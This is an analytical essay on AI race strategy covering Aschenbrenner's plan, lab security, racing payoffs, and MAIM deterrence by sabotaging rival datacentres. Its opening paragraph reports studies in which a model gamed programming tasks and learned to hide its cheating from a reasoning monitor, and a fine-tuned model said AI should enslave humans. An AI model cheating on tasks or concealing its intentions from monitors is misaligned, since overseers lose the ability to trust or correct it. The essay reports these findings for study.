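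Two findings from 2025 bear on Aschenbrenner's plan. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans when asked unrelated questions. Aschenbrenner had hoped that good behaviour would spread from one setting to others, but bad behaviour can spread too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second AI could catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. But when they penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Aschenbrenner had warned against this kind of training, which a laboratory in a hurry would be tempted to use.

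"Situational Awareness" and "Superintelligence Strategy" agree that an all-out race would be very dangerous, but disagree about whether a government that was ahead would slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing reduces the time for safety work from the start. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. A country that races for three years to gain a two-year lead may therefore know less about alignment when it stops than if it had not raced.

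### Security and the chain of command

Aschenbrenner's case for government control is strongest on espionage. In the "Situational Awareness" chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he reports that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI laboratory, rated its own protection at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives some chance against the most capable states. Prosecutors said a Google employee had stolen AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving the notes as PDFs.

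Attackers can also reconstruct the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it, according to War on the Rocks (2025). A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought China could probably steal a model's weights even after a private crash programme to protect them, if stealing them were its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could bring the probability below 10 percent. Researchers would have to work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring, and several people would have to approve any code before it ran.

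Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, notes that a laboratory can keep its weights in one place, while its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few dozen people need the full details of a given breakthrough, and that Wall Street trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour.

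Strict security also slows research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers who would wait for permission to run experiments and might be unable to export their own data. Aschenbrenner accepts a slowdown of perhaps 10 percent, because a lead is worth nothing if China steals it. But the US government has also lost secrets to foreign spies and hackers. Aschenbrenner's own examples include the theft of 22 million security clearance files, and the Manhattan Project employed Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and warns that a national project would not be easy to secure either.

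Aschenbrenner's other reason for government control is legitimacy. He argues that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. The executive would not need employees' help to do this, because AI would by then do most of their work. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for more than two centuries, but the special governance arrangements of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

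But automation would also weaken the restraints on the government. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with an obedient robot army would no longer have to fear a coup, and an American president with the same army would no longer depend on generals who might refuse an order. He sensibly suggests that Congress oversee The Project, that the Senate confirm its senior officials, and that allies act as a further check, but he leaves the design of the chain of command to others. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) does part of that work by proposing seven features to reduce the risks of a project under direct government control.

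Aschenbrenner expects the government to be late and clumsy, but argues that startups under commercial pressure would do worse. That may be true of security against a hostile state. It is less clear for alignment, because many of the people with relevant skills work at the companies and secrecy would keep outside researchers from checking the results.

### Why rivals might not wait

Even if all four premises hold, China may respond before the work is finished, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect extreme escalation to be the typical outcome of a superintelligence Manhattan Project. In one of their scenarios, the United States pulls ahead, escapes sabotage and keeps control of its AI, but does not reach superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but the attempt still damages relations with Beijing, which condemns it as a bid for domination.

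In a note to *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner agrees that states will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's datacenters before it gains a lasting advantage. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a deal that includes a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the benefits. But China would have the most reason to attack just before an American victory became certain, before the offer was made, and afterwards it would have no way to enforce the guarantee.

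He prefers this to an early treaty because he thinks cheating would be too tempting. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more gained a country little. A state that secretly broke an AI treaty might gain complete dominance within months. This is a serious objection to any agreement without inspections. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding avoided the problem because it placed no limits on AI research.

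### The payoffs of racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. They start with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage.

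| Choices | Payoffs as racers see them | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One state races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both states race | 2 each | 1 each |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Strictly speaking, that is right, since a state now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But if the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its choice had no effect on the rival, racing would be the better bet even if there were only a slight chance that the rival would race.

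Their case therefore depends on whether American restraint would make a rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival would certainly race if the United States did. On the revised payoffs, the United States does better by holding back if that lowers the chance of the rival racing to below two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, so the threshold is illustrative. They argue that restraint would make a rival less fearful, and that inspections and sanctions could make racing less attractive. Aschenbrenner thinks China will race in any case, so the main disagreement is about how China would respond.

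### Calling AI a security matter

Some critics charge that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he predicts. They draw on the theory of securitisation, which describes how leaders justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow by presenting an issue as a threat to survival. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to take such measures on behalf of humanity as a whole. According to his dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence. He found that the great powers can agree when they see a common threat to humanity, but put their own power first when they fear each other more.

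Aschenbrenner mostly treats China as the threat and American survival as what needs protecting. According to Sears's theory, this framing makes cooperation against the dangers of AI itself less likely. It may also make it harder for the leading country to slow down, because officials used to thinking in terms of a race may not notice that they have won. For example, the United States continued the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had no bomb.

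Sears's cases do not show that changing the language would be enough. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union had causes other than how officials talked about the bomb, and Aschenbrenner could reply that any government would see the military value of superintelligence for itself. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which builds on Sears's work, adds that when nuclear weapons were invented, people disagreed about whether they were an existential threat. Opinion on AI is similarly divided. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends handling AI through risk management and ordinary policymaking, which would work best if progress were slow enough for legislatures to keep up.

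### The forecasts and events to December 2026

The government has borrowed some of Aschenbrenner's language. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025. In November 2025, President Trump's executive order on the Genesis Mission compared the mission's ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. But the order directs the Department of Energy to build a platform for scientific research from federal data and supercomputers, and does not merge the AI companies or move their researchers to a secure site. The New Atlantis saw Stargate, the plan for giant datacenters centred on Texas, as a step towards The Project, but private companies finance and own it.

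Aschenbrenner praised the export controls on American chips and wanted the government to do more, but policy has since moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the A100, to approved customers in China in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide the fate of the free world would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

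Members of Congress have proposed regulation, which Aschenbrenner thought too slow for an intelligence explosion. In December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that legislators had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would leave companies in charge of building the systems but create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One would also place government evaluators inside the companies.

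In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but the forecast is hard to judge because a successful theft of ideas might leave no public trace. His forecast that The Project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and the end of 2028 is easier to check, since nobody could hide a merger of the leading laboratories for long.

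## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterring a bid for dominance by the threat of sabotage

A government project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to hide, so a rival would know where to find it. Hendrycks and colleagues call any act by a state to disable a rival's AI project a "maiming attack." They argue that expecting such attacks can keep every major power from bidding for dominance.

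### The argument in steps

A government has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether it expects the rival to keep or lose control of the AI, and it also has the means. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also believe a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

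A government that foresees sabotage is then supposed to decide not to start a bid for dominance. This assumes that it believes the threat and would rather give up than fight. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes the assumption explicit by stating that deterrence requires the United States to back down rather than risk a world war.

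Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical strikes on datacentres, and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts on the low rungs gives its rival time to reconsider. The paper recommends that governments get better at cyberattacks so that they are less likely to need missiles.

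### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think governments need to maintain the standoff. They say governments should tell each other which kinds of AI work would provoke an attack, and agree on what each level of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large datacentres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

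Inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from a datacentre that only runs consumer chatbots. AI systems might carry out these inspections, since they could examine code on site and report only whether the facility follows the rules, without revealing trade secrets. States could also set up joint off-switches, which would let them halt a project without attacking it.

A less comfortable requirement is that each side leave its own projects open to attack. The superpowers accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences because a state with good enough defences might feel free to strike first. By this reasoning, Aschenbrenner's plan to move researchers to a secure site and lock down the laboratories would look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

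"Superintelligence Strategy" hopes the standoff will eventually give way to a slow intelligence recursion supervised by several states, which would accept very little risk and negotiate in advance how to share the benefits.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD deters states from using weapons they already have, while MAIM is meant to stop a state from building the capability. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Because the sabotage comes before the threat is complete, the attacker doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. The target doesn't need to know who attacked it either, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent.

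In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, an incoming missile is an unmistakable provocation, and retaliation is nearly certain to succeed. They find that most of these features are missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this comparison judges a policy of preemption by the standards of retaliation. That is a good answer on attribution and second strikes, but a state relying on MAIM must still be able to detect the danger and reliably stop it.

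Preemption also creates a timing problem. A country that relies on sabotage may wait until its rival's AI can block the attack, whereas a country with well-hidden nuclear submarines can wait without losing its ability to retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation.

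*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts part of this contrast into a formula. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike becomes attractive only if the value of victory exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from a nuclear war, and I is a cost the attacker pays in any case. If I is 10 and D is 100, V* is 120 when π is one half but 1,000 when π is one tenth. In the model's AGI race there is no second strike, and a state that holds back does nothing to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe. D therefore drops out of the calculation, and even the prospect of a terrible disaster does not slow anyone down. MAIM is an attempt to change this. If a state that holds back can also stop its rival, its restraint does make a catastrophe less likely.

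### When sabotage would be worthwhile

An example with invented numbers helps sort the objections. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, q the chance that the rival's project would be catastrophic for the state considering an attack, L the loss that successful sabotage would then prevent, and C the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. The state attacks if s × q × L is greater than C. If L is 100, C is 10 and s is 0.5, the state attacks once it believes q is above 0.2.

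| Situation | s | L | C | Attacks if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 |
| The rival protects its project well | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | never attacks |
| Sabotage only delays the project and averts a quarter of the loss | 0.5 | 25 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Retaliation is likely | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 0.8 |

The numbers have no empirical basis, but they show that MAIM depends on more than fear of a rival's project. A government could be certain that the project would ruin it and still not attack, because the attack would probably fail.

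### Judging a rival's project

A state has to estimate q from the outside. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warn in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the example, a government attacks if it puts q at 0.3 but not if it puts it at 0.1, and a modest error in intelligence could account for the difference.

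Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. Their remedy is inspection, which states would accept under the threat of sabotage. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish an activity it can't see, so it would need inspections before it could use the threat to obtain them. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be blackmail on a larger scale.

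The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks has proposed a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Abecassis objects that this red line comes very late, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, and that deterrence doesn't require exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is.

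Ambiguity works better in that case because everyone notices when the power goes out. By contrast, automated research could grow from the three agent-days that OpenAI reported for each day of human research to thirty or three hundred without any single step that a foreign government would recognise as the start of a recursion.

Governments' beliefs about AI may matter more than their intelligence reports. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He still gives a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect a near-total loss of power if the United States reaches it alone. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examined which factors push states towards preventive war. The newsletter Import AI draws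 the lesson that teaching leaders how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. MAIM faces the same difficulty because it deters nobody until governments take superintelligence seriously.

Reassurance has the opposite effect, because a government that expects to remain safe if its rival wins has little reason to attack. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that each choose to race or pause, includes this possibility, a "safe loss". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make a safe loss believable by committing not to trample its adversaries. It finds this hard when adversaries are already convinced of the worst, and more promising when they are unsure. The same is true in the invented example, where promises that lowered q from 0.3 to 0.15 would prevent an attack, but promises that lowered it from 0.9 to 0.6 would not.

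### Whether sabotage would work

Critics also doubt that sabotage would succeed. Mazarr cites Rehman and colleagues, who argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney expect developers to rebuild destroyed datacentres or spread training over many sites. Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI may also strengthen the defence, because a large project could use its own AIs to find and fix the bugs that attackers need.

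Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection takes time and money that a racing state would otherwise spend on research. A state that hardened its datacentres while refusing inspections would also reveal its intentions. The argument is persuasive for the next few years, while frontier training depends on a few enormous sites. It would be less persuasive if better algorithms let developers train the same system on far fewer chips.

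Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both slowed down but kept going. He admits the sample is small.

How much a state gains by delaying the leader depends on how far behind it is. If a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks, a six-month delay could be enough for a close rival to catch up, but it would do little for a country that is years behind. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that Russia, with its weak AI industry, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

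### Retaliation, and whether the threat deters

A state that attacks could face devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect opinion to change as governments understand the danger. They observe that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. In the meantime, the ladder is supposed to limit the harm, because a state can begin with covert action and escalate only if it has to. But the mildest actions are also the least likely to stop a determined project, while missiles would do more damage and invite more retaliation. In the example, s and C would tend to rise together, so a government may never have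 an option with both a good chance of success and a low C.

Even if sabotage is worthwhile and everyone knows it, the leading state might still race. Rehman and colleagues argue that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as being attacked, since it loses the programme either way. As an invented example, if the leader values success at 100, the project costs 20 and sabotage succeeds half the time, racing is still worth 30 on average. The threat would deter the leader only if sabotage succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

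Threatening to destroy something besides the AI project would make the deterrent stronger. Abecassis thinks MAIM would have to include such threats, and that they would be far more dangerous than threats of sabotage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on if it expected a strong response. Even if one did, they argue, the pressure would force it to spend on defences and might push it towards less risky methods than a recursion. This is a weaker claim than the original one, because the race would continue, but a policy that made it slower and more expensive may still be worth having.

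Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that China would take action that delays American AI by at least six months if it expected to lose nearly all its power, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with his 70 percent estimate for China's beliefs, this gives about a 25 percent chance that all three conditions hold. These are rough personal guesses, but they suggest that a sympathetic reader can take MAIM seriously without treating it as the default.

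### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and harden its datacentres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

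Hendrycks and Mazarr therefore give opposite advice on whether to harden datacentres. Mazarr can recommend hardening them because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives one country complete power. If he is right, protecting projects removes the temptation to strike them. But if a recursion could turn a small lead into dominance within months, protecting the leader's project would deprive rivals of their last means of stopping it.

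### Attacks on datacentres in 2026

States have begun to attack datacentres, though for other reasons. On 1 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third datacentre, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Iran struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain again in April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). In July, the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site's central infrastructure in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* found no confirmation from Amazon.

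AI played some part in the choice of targets. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the American military ran some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks. According to Iranian statements, the attacks were aimed at datacentres that supported the enemy's military and intelligence operations. The attacks targeted computing that an enemy was already using in a war, and none of these reports describes an attempt to stop the development of a more powerful AI.

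The strikes do support the claim that large datacentres are easy to damage. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that in September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain facility and one of its zones in the Emirates. But its customers moved their work to other regions, much as critics of MAIM expect AI developers to do. Iran was also already at war, so each further strike raised its risks less than a peacetime attack on American soil would raise China's. Covert sabotage of a training run would be harder to detect than these strikes, since the developer might mistake it for an ordinary fault.
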